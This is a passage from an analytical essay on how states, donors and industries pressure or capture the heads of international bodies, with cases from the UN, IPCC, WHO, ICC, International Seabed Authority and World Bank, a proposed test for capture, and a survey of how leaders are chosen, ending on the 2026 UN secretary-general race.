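Boutros Boutros-Ghali became UN Secretary-General in 1992. In June 1996 American officials told the *New York Times* that they would oppose a second term and that the decision was "irrevocable", according to a chronology from the Global Policy Forum. On 19 November the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, vetoed his reappointment in the Security Council, where the other fourteen members voted for him.

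Albright told the Council that Boutros-Ghali had lost the confidence of Congress, as Deseret News' *U.S. Vetoes a Second Term for U.N. Secretary General* (1996) reported. He had, and this mattered because the United States owed the UN $1.5 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Feud With UN Runs Deep* reported that Congress was unlikely to pay until he left. The United States also said that he had resisted reform. He was certainly high-handed, and The New Republic recalled his remark that he disciplined subordinates through "stealth and sudden violence".

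Meisler (1996), in *Getting Rid of Boutros-Ghali*, doubted that reform was the real reason for US opposition to Boutros-Ghali, who had cut senior posts and held the budget down. 1996 was also an election year, and an American official quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *UN Head Denied 2nd Term* called him "radioactive" to a significant part of the public. Many Americans blamed him for the deaths of US soldiers in Somalia in 1993, although those soldiers were under American command. The United States vetoed his second term even though he had at times given way to Washington, as IPS recalled in its obituary, *UN Chief Denied Second Term by a Livid US Veto* (2016).

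Kofi Annan of Ghana, whom Washington favoured, replaced Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Annan merged departments and abolished about 1,000 posts, so the United States got some of the reform it had asked for. But Congress did not agree to pay most of the arrears until 1999, and it attached further conditions. The change of head made little visible difference to peacekeeping, the UN's largest operation. The number of troops had already fallen from more than 70,000 in 1993 to about 25,000 by the end of 1996. It rose again from 1999, when the Security Council authorised new missions in places such as Kosovo and East Timor.

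Nor did the veto produce an obedient successor. In 2004 Annan called the American-led invasion of Iraq illegal.

### Watson loses an election

In 2002 the United States also helped to replace Robert Watson as chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), this time without a veto or dismissal. Watson, a British atmospheric scientist, was one of the best-known advocates of urgent action on climate change. The panel's member governments elect the chair, each with one vote.

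In February 2001, Randy Randol, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil, sent the new Bush administration a memo about the American officials and scientists involved in the panel's work. In the memo, reproduced in Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*, he asked whether Watson could "be replaced now" at the request of the United States. According to The New York Times, Randol also accused Watson of using leaked drafts to further a personal agenda. In April 2002 the administration declined to renominate Watson and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist. Brown (2002) reported that this was the first contest for the post since the panel was founded. Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002).

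The White House said that the memo had no bearing on its decisions. The timing doesn't prove otherwise, since the vote came fourteen months after the memo, and an administration sceptical of climate policy had reason to oppose Watson without an oil company's prompting. The NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist*, from the environmental group that released the memo, notes that the decision came just after closed meetings with oil, utility and car lobbyists, which suggests industry influence but doesn't prove it.

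There was also a reasonable case for Pachauri, since both earlier chairmen had been Europeans and developing countries had good reason to want one of their own. The United States had only one of 125 votes, so most of Pachauri's support must have come from governments with other motives.

If ExxonMobil hoped for softer findings, it did not get them. Under Watson, the 2001 assessment judged it likely, meaning a chance of at least 66%, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. Under Pachauri, the 2007 assessment raised this to very likely, or more than 90%, and the one published in 2013 and 2014 judged it extremely likely, or at least 95%, that humans were the main cause of recent warming. The evidence had grown stronger, and a chair has few ways to keep it out of the reports, because hundreds of scientists write them, other experts review them, and governments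 approve the summaries line by line.

The chair has more freedom as a public speaker, so replacing Watson with Pachauri may have mattered in that role. Nobody knows how much more outspoken or effective Watson would have been. But Pachauri also spoke out, and in 2007 he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the panel's behalf.

### The Soviet boycott of Trygve Lie

The only earlier veto of this kind was by the Soviet Union, and the United States condemned it. In June 1950 Trygve Lie, the UN's first secretary-general, supported the UN's military defence of South Korea, which the Security Council had authorised while the Soviet delegate was staying away. The Soviet Union then vetoed a second term for Lie, but the General Assembly extended his term by three years anyway.

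Moscow replied that extending Lie's term was illegal, since the UN Charter requires the Security Council's recommendation for an appointment. The General Assembly answered that prolonging a term is not an appointment, which was a convenient distinction. From February 1951 the Soviet government refused to recognise Lie, addressed its letters to the secretariat instead of to him, and left him off its guest lists. He announced his resignation in November 1952 and left the following spring. The boycott was not the only cause, because American investigators looking for communists on his staff were also wearing him down.

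The boycott did not change the UN's largest commitment, the war in Korea, which continued under an American command that Lie had never controlled. But he lost any chance to mediate, because one side of the Cold War would not talk to him. A boycott therefore does more harm to a head whose work depends on being acceptable to both sides than to one who mainly runs programmes.

In 1960 the Soviet Union went further and tried to change the office itself. It accused Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, of running the UN operation in the Congo for the West. The complaint had some basis. During a power struggle that September, UN officials had closed the capital's airport and radio station, which hurt Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister Moscow supported. The senior UN official there was an American. Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the secretary-general with three people, one each from the Western,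 socialist and neutral states, who could block one another.

The UN could then have done nothing new unless all three agreed. Many newly independent states, whose support Khrushchev wanted, preferred a single secretary-general who could act. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in 1961, the Soviet Union accepted U Thant of Burma, who promised to consult a small group of advisers that included an American and a Soviet official. By then the Security Council had widened the Congo operation's authority to use force, so the proposal had not stopped the operation Moscow disliked. The Soviet Union also refused to pay for the operation, as did France.

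### Withholding dues and walking out

A member can stop paying its dues without anyone's agreement. Under the UN Charter, a state that owes two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, which is a slow and fairly mild penalty. Leaving is more drastic, and the latest major case is the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization.

President Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO. His successor cancelled the notice, but Trump gave it again on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His order accused the WHO of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform, yielding to political influence from other members and charging the United States unfairly. An independent panel set up by the WHO gave the first accusation some support, finding in 2021 that the organisation could have declared an emergency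 at least a week earlier. The complaint about money was weaker, because members' dues mostly follow national income and much of the difference between American and Chinese payments was money the United States had chosen to give.

The United States left the WHO without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. In May 2025 the other members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for the next two years, 21% below the original proposal, and the WHO planned to cut nearly a quarter of its staff. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, kept his post. The members also adopted a pandemic agreement that the United States had stopped negotiating, so they kept their agenda but had less money to carry it out.

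Still, the WHO's staffing and spending priorities did change. American earmarked contributions had paid for a large part of its work on polio, HIV and tuberculosis, so their loss hit those programmes hardest, regardless of what Tedros would have preferred to cut. A donor can therefore change an organisation's priorities without persuading or replacing its head. But the United States also gave up its vote on Tedros's successor in 2027.

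UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, is a better example of money changing both the head and the agenda. The United States left at the end of 1984 and Britain a year later. They objected to how the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, managed the agency, and to its campaign for a "new world information order", which they feared would justify state control of the press. M'Bow gave up his bid for a third term in 1987, and his successor, Federico Mayor, dropped the campaign, though the end of the Cold War might have ended it anyway. Britain returned only in 1997 and the United States in 2003, long after they had got most of what they asked for.

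### Sanctions on the officials of a court

Since 2025 the United States has imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which requires neither a vote nor membership. The United States never joined the court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. Its president, a judge, leads the court, but an independent prosecutor chooses which cases to pursue, so the power over priorities lies mainly with the prosecutor. In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister.

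*Life under sanctions* (2026) dates the current US sanctions campaign against ICC prosecutors and judges to 2025. Sanctions freeze a person's American assets and forbid American companies to deal with them, and banks elsewhere often close their accounts to be safe. In August 2026 the United States also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). By October, the ICC counted thirteen judges and prosecutors under sanctions.

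On 9 October 2026 the United States announced sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that they are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. The delay gives the court and its supporters what *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) calls a six-month ultimatum.

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, objects that the ICC has pursued officials whose governments never accepted its jurisdiction (Massoud, 2026, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*). This is a serious argument because treaties normally bind only the states that join them. The court answers that a country may try foreigners for crimes committed on its own territory, and that its members have handed that power to the court. Lawyers still dispute whether this covers a sitting head of government.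 But Rubio's promise to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece", reported in AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026), goes well beyond a dispute over jurisdiction.

The judges of the International Criminal Court have not obviously given in to US pressure. In December 2025 the appeals chamber rejected an Israeli challenge to the investigation, and three days later the United States sanctioned two judges who had voted with the majority. Any slowdown in the prosecutor's work would be hard to attribute to that pressure, because the prosecutor, Karim Khan, went on leave in May 2025 over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies.

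A more troubling episode began earlier, in 2020, when the first Trump administration sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged torture by Americans. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September Khan, newly in office, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and "deprioritise" the rest, which included the American cases. He cited limited resources and the scale of those two groups' crimes, both plausible reasons. Because the sanctions had already been lifted, nobody can show that they influenced him. But this is the closest match in all these cases between what a powerful state wanted and what an organisation then stopped doing.

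### Threats that nobody has to carry out

A dismissal usually means that a threat has failed. Washington first asked Brazil's government to have Bustani resign and take another post. Bustani later told the members that, had he agreed, his critics would have given him a dignified exit and even praised his record. Historians would then have seen his departure as an ordinary change of job.

He also tried to compromise. On 5 April 2002 he wrote to all the members' foreign ministers that he would not give the largest contributors special treatment. According to Mahley, he privately offered the same day to let the United States choose an American as his next deputy, replacing the Australian whose term was about to end. Mahley read the offer aloud to embarrass him. If Washington had accepted, its funding threat would have gained it influence over a senior post, and the other members might never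 have known why an American was chosen.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why this happens. Suppose a head values keeping the post at 100 points and winning a dispute over one inspection at 20. The head should give way whenever the chance of losing the post over the dispute is more than one in five. Now suppose that a member threatens 20 such heads, 16 give way, and the member removes one of the four who refuse. Dismissal looks rare because the public record shows only one, but the threats changed 16 decisions. The dismissal also makes the next threat more believable, including to heads of other organisations. The same reasoning applies wherever a head can give way more quietly than a member can carry out its threat.

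This also makes the argument easy to abuse, because a critic can read any silence as obedience. A head who agrees with Washington, as Amano seems to have done on Iran, behaves much like one who is afraid of it. Patterns across many decisions are better evidence. Stone found that American aid was associated with lighter IMF conditions only for vulnerable borrowers. That is hard to explain without some pressure, and hardly any of that pressure became public.

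In *US sanctions*, Anderson (2026) reports that the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggested the American government may see the criminal court as an "institutional pilot", a trial of methods it could use elsewhere. If so, the sanctions may already be affecting heads of other bodies whom no government has threatened. These heads might order fewer inspections or leave names out of reports, and researchers can rarely count such omissions.

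## How does a head or a secretariat become captured?

A head who drops a name from a report after a telephone call has given in to pressure once, but if the secretariat then leaves that name out for years, critics will say the organisation has been captured. Environmental campaigners say this of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, and a mining company has said that the campaigners themselves captured it. The Trump administration made a similar charge against the WHO. People make this charge so often that it needs a test.

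### A test for capture

*Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a paper from the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4, defines regulatory capture as an industry's domination of its regulator, which then serves the industry instead of the public. But people disagree about what serves the public, so anyone who dislikes a decision can call it captured. The American scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in 2013 that researchers diagnose capture too easily. They wanted proof that policy had moved away from a stated public interest, and that the industry had intended and helped to cause the shift.

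International organisations have a written mandate, which is easier to check a decision against than the public interest. A charge of capture then needs three things:

- an identifiable outside interest, meaning a named state, donor, industry or faction that gains;
- a channel through which that interest can reach the people who decide;
- decisions that depart from the mandate in that interest's favour, over a long enough time that a single lapse cannot explain them.

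Suppose an AI agency's statute requires it to test every frontier model before release but lets the head choose the date. A company asks for a test in March instead of January, and the head agrees. This is accommodation, because the mandate left the date open. If the head lets the company release that model and its next two untested, the agency has departed from its mandate. Evidence of a channel of influence, such as a job the company had promised the head, would then support a claim of capture.

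The test is strict and will miss some cases of capture. Few mandates specify which danger an organisation should study first, so an outside interest can push a subject to the bottom of the list for a decade without anyone breaking a rule. Capture is harder to prove when the mandate is vaguer.

### Channels that run through the head

The most direct channel of capture is the hope of another term or office, such as ElBaradei's third term or the UN post that Grossi wants. The prospect of a later job in the regulated industry is a less visible influence. Companies don't have to promise anything if officials have seen their predecessors move to well-paid jobs there. An official may make a favourable decision years before taking such a job, so outsiders rarely connect the two. U4 found a revolving door at the seabed authority, with the same people moving between the secretariat, advisory bodies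 and mining contractors.

Capture can also come through an official's loyalty to their home state. USCC's *People’s Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2025), a memo from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists Chinese nationals in senior posts across dozens of organisations. One is Qu Dongyu, who was a Chinese vice-minister of agriculture before he became head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 2019. The memo shows that a channel of influence might exist, but it does not examine whether any decision changed. A similar list of Americans could start with the World Bank, whose board has only ever chosen American presidents. A country gains a few extra posts when its national leads an agency, but this falls far short of the agency departing from its mandate.

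Both channels close, or at least change, when the head leaves.

### Channels that any head would inherit

Earmarked money can change an organisation's priorities whoever leads it, as the American withdrawal from the WHO showed. A head can refuse the money, but few do, because the programme it pays for would shrink and staff would lose their jobs.

An agency's reliance on the industry it regulates for knowledge is harder still to remove. *Navigating private-sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* (Lily, Robb and Harrould-Kolieb, 2026) notes that the companies and state bodies exploring the seabed supply most of the knowledge about the sites. They have also been the main source for the Authority's estimates of what mining would earn, which it will use to set the fees it charges them. Even a contractor acting in good faith will report high costs if it expects them,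 and the fee will come out lower. An AI agency would depend on AI companies in much the same way.

Staff who share one outlook can create a similar bias without any outsider's involvement. In 2011 the IMF's own evaluation office blamed the Fund's failure to warn of the 2008 financial crisis on groupthink and what it called intellectual capture. It reported that economists hesitated to challenge the authorities of rich countries, who had better data on their own banks. Large banks gained from the light scrutiny, but nobody has shown that they arranged it, so the episode does not meet one part of the test. The two managing directors in those years, de Rato and Strauss-Kahn, came from opposite political camps, but neither changed the staff consensus in time to warn of the crisis. A head can change such a consensus only slowly, through hiring.

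The last channel of capture is a mandate to both promote and regulate a technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs for nuclear power until Congress voted to split it in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its safety rules. The IAEA still has both jobs. Law and Ho (2023) asked what AI governance could learn from the IAEA in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*

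The argument for having one agency both promote a technology and police it is that promotion helps with policing. Many countries without nuclear weapons joined the IAEA for its technical help, and might not have let inspectors in without it. But Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, the work of making and reprocessing reactor fuel. The causation could run the other way, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for this help. Even so, the finding suggests that the two aims can conflict.

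Having both aims is probably less dangerous than depending on one of them for money. The IAEA's dues do not rise when a country builds a reactor. But the seabed authority is eventually supposed to be funded by mining revenue, and U4 notes that its members could then stop paying dues. This gives the authority, whoever its head is, a reason to want mining to start.

### The International Seabed Authority

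The Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, an area covering about half the Earth's surface. Under the UN treaty that created it, the minerals there are the common heritage of humankind, and the Authority must both organise mining and protect marine life. It has issued more than thirty exploration contracts. Nobody has yet mined the area commercially, and the rules for doing so are unfinished.

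Michael Lodge, a British lawyer who had worked at the International Seabed Authority since its early years, was its secretary-general from 2017 to 2024. The main investigation of his closeness to the mining industry is the Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022). Some of its findings look bad but don't show that this closeness affected any decision. Lodge appeared in a promotional video for DeepGreen, now The Metals Company, while it was courting investors. He helped two executives of another contractor unveil a mining machine on stage. He also hosted a dinner for 15, including DeepGreen's chief executive, Gerard Barron, with a bar bill of $1,230.

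Other findings concern the Authority's work more directly. In 2018 Lodge told mining executives at a private meeting that he had no major concerns about how contractors were performing. Yet the Authority's summary of their data two years earlier showed that some had taken only one biological sample for every 4,000 square miles. The Authority kept the names of contractors who failed to report environmental data secret, even from its members. Two of its scientists, Sandor Mulsow and Stefan Bräger, published a paper in September 2018 criticising weak enforcement. Bräger left later that year after the secretariat reclassified his post. Mulsow, the Authority's top environmental official, said that it forced him to retire in 2019.

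The Authority replied through a lawyer, whose answers the Los Angeles Times published as *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022). The lawyer said that visiting contractors and their ships was part of the secretary-general's job, and that the Authority had little control over how others used the pictures. The lawyer also said that the secretariat was not responsible for judging the quality of contractors' data, and that the Council of 36 states and the Assembly of all members decided on mining rules, not the secretariat. All regulators have to balance competing interests, according to the lawyer, and it was a mistake to call this a conflict of interest. About the two scientists, the Authority said only that it had followed its rules.

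Much of this reply holds up. The treaty assumes that mining will happen, so a secretary-general who speaks well of it is not departing from the mandate. Lodge could not approve a contract alone. A commission of experts recommends each one, and the Council can reject a recommendation only with two-thirds of its members and a majority in each of its voting groups, one of which consists of major investors in seabed mining. The companies also did not get what they most wanted during his eight years, a finished set of mining rules.

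The reply is weakest on environmental data, because the treaty requires the Authority to protect marine life, and it can hardly do that without knowing what lives there. The Authority departed from that duty in the contractors' favour when it tolerated poor data for years and hid who supplied it. But the thin sampling began before Lodge took office, and an outside review had reported in 2016 that contractors had little environmental data after a decade of work. The evidence is consistent with the Authority already favouring its contractors and Lodge seeing little need to correct that.

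His campaign for a third term raised a different suspicion. Kiribati, which had nominated him, owned a company with an exploration contract. Its ambassador, Teburoro Tito, asked to meet the delegation from Brazil, which had nominated the oceanographer Leticia Carvalho. According to *The Japan Times* (2024), Carvalho said that Tito offered her the deputy post if she withdrew, with the top job to follow after four years. Tito called it a suggestion and denied any quid pro quo. In a *New York Times* interview republished by the Pacific news agency PINA, he also said that Lodge had approved the plan. Lodge dismissed the various allegations against him as "rumors, gossip and hearsay". If Tito's account is right, a state with a stake in mining was bargaining over the regulator's two most senior posts.

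Members elected Carvalho on 2 August 2024 by 79 votes to 34, according to ABC News' *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining*. The Authority has since spent nearly two years under a head not known for being close to miners, which makes it possible to see which channels of influence ended when Lodge left.

Its public tone changed quickly. The Metals Company announced in March 2025 that it would seek permission to mine from the United States, which never joined the treaty, and Carvalho warned that any such unilateral mining would violate international law. In January 2026 she asked 21 contractors about possible breaches of their obligations, and all of them reported none. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company then asked an international court to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July its judges told the Authority to explain its procedure to the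 companies and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the subsidiaries' cases the first contentious ones heard by the court's seabed chamber. But the Council had asked Carvalho for the inquiry in 2025, after the company turned to the United States, and might well have asked Lodge for the same.

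Financial management and oversight have changed a little. In *Statement on Agenda Item Number 9*, Carvalho (2026) told members that the previous administration had skipped three years of authorised payments into a fund for science and training, and that she had paid the $1.2 million in arrears, though she acknowledged that auditors and the finance committee had accepted her predecessor's approach. She also supports auditing closer to UN standards. Members discussed a whistleblowing policy in July but have not agreed on its text.

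The companies' access has changed much less. Lily and colleagues describe closed negotiations in 2025 that contractors' employees attended as members of national delegations, while the Authority barred environmental groups. Contractors are still the only outside group that has an annual meeting with the secretariat. In 2026 the Authority did begin circulating environmental groups' letters to all members, as it already did with contractors' letters. The mining rules remain unfinished, and in July the Council extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. In 2025 nine countries that held or sponsored contracts sat on every body that supervises contracts. No secretary-general can change that, because states elect one another to these seats.

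### The Doing Business rankings

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rank because investors and newspapers followed the rankings. In 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank hired the American law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported its findings in September 2021.

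WilmerHale's main finding concerned the edition published in October 2017. In the draft results, China fell from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, for a large capital increase. According to WilmerHale, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the team to look for changes in method that would help China, and Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and second in command, and her adviser Simeon Djankov pressed for changes to particular data. The team changed China's figures on starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes, and China stayed at 78th. WilmerHale also found that staff had improperly changed data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the edition published in 2019, and linked the Saudi change partly to the advice that the country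 was buying from the Bank.

Georgieva had been the IMF's managing director since 2019, so her job was at stake. She said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her and had only asked staff to check the data again. Her lawyer complained that the investigators had treated her as a witness and then accused her, which WilmerHale disputed. Shanta Devarajan, who had supervised the team, said publicly that Georgieva had never pressured him to change the data. After eight meetings, the IMF's board concluded on 11 October that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and declared its full confidence in her. She is now in her second term.

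The board had to decide only whether to dismiss its head over conduct in an earlier job, not whether outside pressure had distorted the ranking, and the witnesses contradicted one another. Among the large shareholders, several European governments supported her and the United States was more doubtful, so politics probably influenced the result in both directions. The board's decision did not affect the corrected figure, because the Bank's own review had already put China back in 85th place.

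This case meets most of the test for capture. The interest is clear, and so is the channel, since the Bank needed the government's support for its capital. Altering data to protect a member's rank also plainly departs from the mandate of a report meant to measure countries impartially. But the evidence does not show that the influence lasted. China rose to 46th and then 31st in the next two editions, and the review did not attribute either rise to altered data. One altered edition shows that a powerful member could influence the ranking, which is serious, but not that it had captured the Bank.

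The pressure came through the offices of the two most senior officials, but part of the cause would have remained under different leaders. The Bank was selling governments advice on improving their business rules while also grading those rules. A panel of outside academics that reviewed the method in the same month objected to this combination. It resembles the conflict between promoting and policing, with consultancy fees in place of mining revenue. The Bank closed *Doing Business* in September 2021, and its successor, *Business Ready*, does not give countries a single overall rank for officials to fight over.

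### Earmarked money at the WHO

The WHO can spend members' dues wherever its budget requires, unlike earmarked money. Dues came to $957 million in the two-year budget for 2022–23, about a fifth of its planned spending on regular programmes. Nearly all the rest came from voluntary contributions, and donors tied roughly nine-tenths of that money to purposes they had chosen.

The current share of earmarked money has to be estimated. Members raised dues by 20% for 2024–25 and by another 20% for 2026–27, which would bring them to about $1.4 billion, or $1.1 billion without the American share. Dues would then cover between 26% and 33% of the present $4.2 billion budget. If donors still earmark nine-tenths of the rest, earmarked money pays for roughly 60–67% of regular programmes. Donors also earmark almost all the money for polio eradication and emergency appeals, which are funded on top of that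 budget.

Dues cover a larger share of the budget than in 2022 mostly because the budget has shrunk. If members had adopted the $5.3 billion budget originally proposed, dues without the United States would have covered about 20% of it, hardly more than before.

Some evidence suggests that voluntary funding shifts a secretariat's priorities. In a 2008 *Lancet* article, David Stuckler and colleagues compared the WHO's spending with the burden of disease. In 2006–07 the WHO allocated 87% of its budget to infectious diseases, 12% to non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer, and under 1% to injuries and violence, although non-communicable diseases already caused most deaths worldwide. A larger share of voluntary contributions than of dues went to infectious diseases, but dues favoured them too. The burden of disease is also only a rough guide to what the WHO's budget should look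 like, because the WHO may reasonably spend more on diseases that cross borders or that cheap drugs can cure.

A 2025 study in *BMJ Global Health* looked at the Gates Foundation, for years one of the WHO's two or three largest donors. More than half of the roughly $5.5 billion the foundation had given the WHO since 2000 went to polio, which by then paralysed very few people. It is unclear how much this diverted the WHO from other work. The WHO might not have received the money otherwise, and staff hired for polio have done other work, including tracing contacts when Ebola reached Nigeria in 2014. But a large polio programme also takes up the limited time of managers and country offices.

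Margaret Chan, the director-general during that Ebola epidemic, did not dispute the charge. She told the *New York Times* in 2014 that her budget was "driven by what I call donor interests". Members had roughly halved the WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises shortly before the epidemic, and she had an obvious motive to blame the donors for a slow response. But her successor, Tedros, has made the same complaint and campaigned for the rise in dues. The WHO's formal defence is that donors can pay only for work within a budget the Assembly has approved, and that polio eradication has been the Assembly's own goal since 1988.

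That defence rebuts the charge of capture. Donors are identifiable interests and can exert influence by earmarking money, but paying for polio work does not depart from a mandate that covers nearly all of health. The donors also want different things. Yet outside money has probably shaped the WHO's work more than mining companies shaped the seabed authority's or China shaped the World Bank's. Although no one has captured the WHO in the strict sense, its head still cannot reallocate most of its budget. Chan and Tedros both wanted to change this, but over nearly two decades they have only begun to.

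### When the losing side makes the charge

People who lose an argument inside an organisation have a motive to claim that someone improperly influenced the result. In April 2025, when his company was turning to Washington, Gerard Barron wrote in a letter quoted by RNZ (2025) that "a faction of States allied with environmental NGOs" was influencing the Authority. Joseph Stiglitz, the Nobel laureate in economics, called the campaign against Georgieva a coup attempt. Washington complained of mismanagement when it wanted Bustani removed, and in 2024 the most serious allegations against Lodge surfaced weeks before the vote.

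A losing party's allegation of capture proves little by itself, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 disputes involve real capture, and the losers allege it in 16 of those 20 and in 48 of the other 80. Then 16 of the 64 allegations are true, or 25%, which is only slightly higher than the 20% of all disputes that involve capture. Now suppose investigators find altered records in 8 of the 20 captured cases and in 2 of the other 80. Eight of those ten cases involve real capture, so altered records are much stronger evidence than an allegation.

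The accuser's motive therefore matters less than whether a third party can check the claim. Anyone with the *Doing Business* data could recalculate China's rank and get 85th, even if Georgieva's opponents wanted her job. The timing of an accusation also helps in judging it. The vote-buying stories about Lodge may well have been campaign material, but Mulsow and Bräger published their criticism while they still worked for him, and the Los Angeles Times investigation came out two years before the election.

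Barron's own charge has some support under the test. The treaty requires the Authority to write mining rules. Nauru, which sponsors one of his subsidiaries, invoked a clause in 2021 that gave the Council two years to finish them, and the Council missed the deadline. The Authority decides nearly everything by consensus, so a minority that wants no mining can delay the rules indefinitely. By July 2026, 46 countries supported a pause or moratorium, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). But the deadline passed under Lodge, not Carvalho. The states delaying the rules are also members who argue their case openly in the governing body, where the treaty expects them to disagree. Their delay would be evidence of capture only if an outside interest were working through them, and Barron offered no evidence that environmental groups control those governments.

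Lodge's case has not been examined in this way. Soon after her election, Carvalho told E&E News (*Seabed mining leader vows to investigate predecessor*) that she supported an investigation of his record. U4 found no sign of an independent investigation, and no body with the power to carry one out, because the Authority is outside the UN's system of inspectors and ethics officers. The accusations therefore remain unproven, and Lodge has had no chance to clear his name.

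## How should the head be chosen?

States first gain influence over a head while candidates are competing for the job. Lodge's last campaign led to allegations of a bargain over the seabed authority's two top posts, and Grossi's run for UN secretary-general raises doubts about his motives for decisions he might have made anyway. The selection procedure determines whom a candidate has to please, and its most important feature is whether a single state can block a candidate.

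### Five procedures

At the United Nations, governments nominate candidates for Secretary-General, and the Security Council's 15 members then hold straw polls, informal secret ballots in which each member marks every name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". When one candidate looks acceptable, the Council votes formally, and the candidate needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council then sends that one name to the General Assembly, which can appoint by simple majority and has never refused. Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) traces the single name to a 1946 resolution which said only that this "would be desirable", so the Council could offer the Assembly a choice, though it never has.

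At the IAEA, the 35-member Board votes in secret until a candidate has two-thirds of the votes cast, and the General Conference then approves the choice. If no candidate reaches that threshold, the Board can reopen nominations. It did so in 2009 after neither Amano nor Minty reached two-thirds in March, and Amano won in July. When Amano died in July 2019, the Board named a senior official, Cornel Feruta, as acting director general within days. Feruta then ran for the post and lost to Grossi, who won 24 of the 35 votes that October.

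Until 2017, the WHO's Executive Board picked one person and the World Health Assembly confirmed the choice. Now the candidates answer questions from all the member states, the Board shortlists up to three, and the Assembly elects one by secret ballot. In 2017 Tedros led the first round with 95 votes, against 52 for David Nabarro of Britain and 38 for Sania Nishtar of Pakistan. He beat Nabarro by 121 to 62 in the second round, one vote short of the two-thirds he needed, and won the third by 133 to 50. If neither had reached two-thirds, the rules would have required a smaller majority in later rounds.

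The World Bank and the IMF weight votes by members' financial shares. By custom, an American has run the Bank and a European has run the Fund since the two institutions were founded. The United States, the European Union's members, Britain and Japan together hold just over half of the IMF's votes, so they can maintain the custom without a written rule. Both boards now invite nominations from any member, but when the Bank last chose a president, in 2023, Ajay Banga was the only nominee. The United States also has a say in which European runs the IMF. In 2000 it refused to accept Germany's candidate, Caio Koch-Weser, and the Europeans put forward another German, Horst Köhler.

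Each government has one vote when the climate panel elects its chair, and the top two candidates go to a run-off if nobody wins a majority. In 2023 Jim Skea of Britain beat Thelma Krug of Brazil by 90 votes to 69. Governments can probably risk such an open contest because the chair controls little money and few staff.

| Body | Who decides | Least opposition that can stop a candidate |
|---|---|---|
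| United Nations | Security Council, then General Assembly | One permanent member |
| IAEA | Board, then General Conference | 12 of 35 Board members |
| WHO | All members, from the Board's shortlist | Just over a third of votes at first, half later |
| World Bank and IMF | Board, with votes weighted by money | Half of the votes on paper, the United States in practice |
| Climate panel | All member governments | Half of the votes |

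### The race for UN secretary-general in 2026

The Security Council began its straw polls in July and had held ten by 30 November without agreeing on anybody. As of 4 December it still had not, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Eight candidates remained. The permanent members vote on red ballots in some rounds, which shows how many of them oppose a candidate but not which ones. The Council does not publish the results, but they leak within hours. These are the figures for the four leading candidates in the tenth poll:

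| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The reports of the leak differ on how many discouraging votes Rodrigues-Birkett received. The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026) gives seven, and ABC News gives five.

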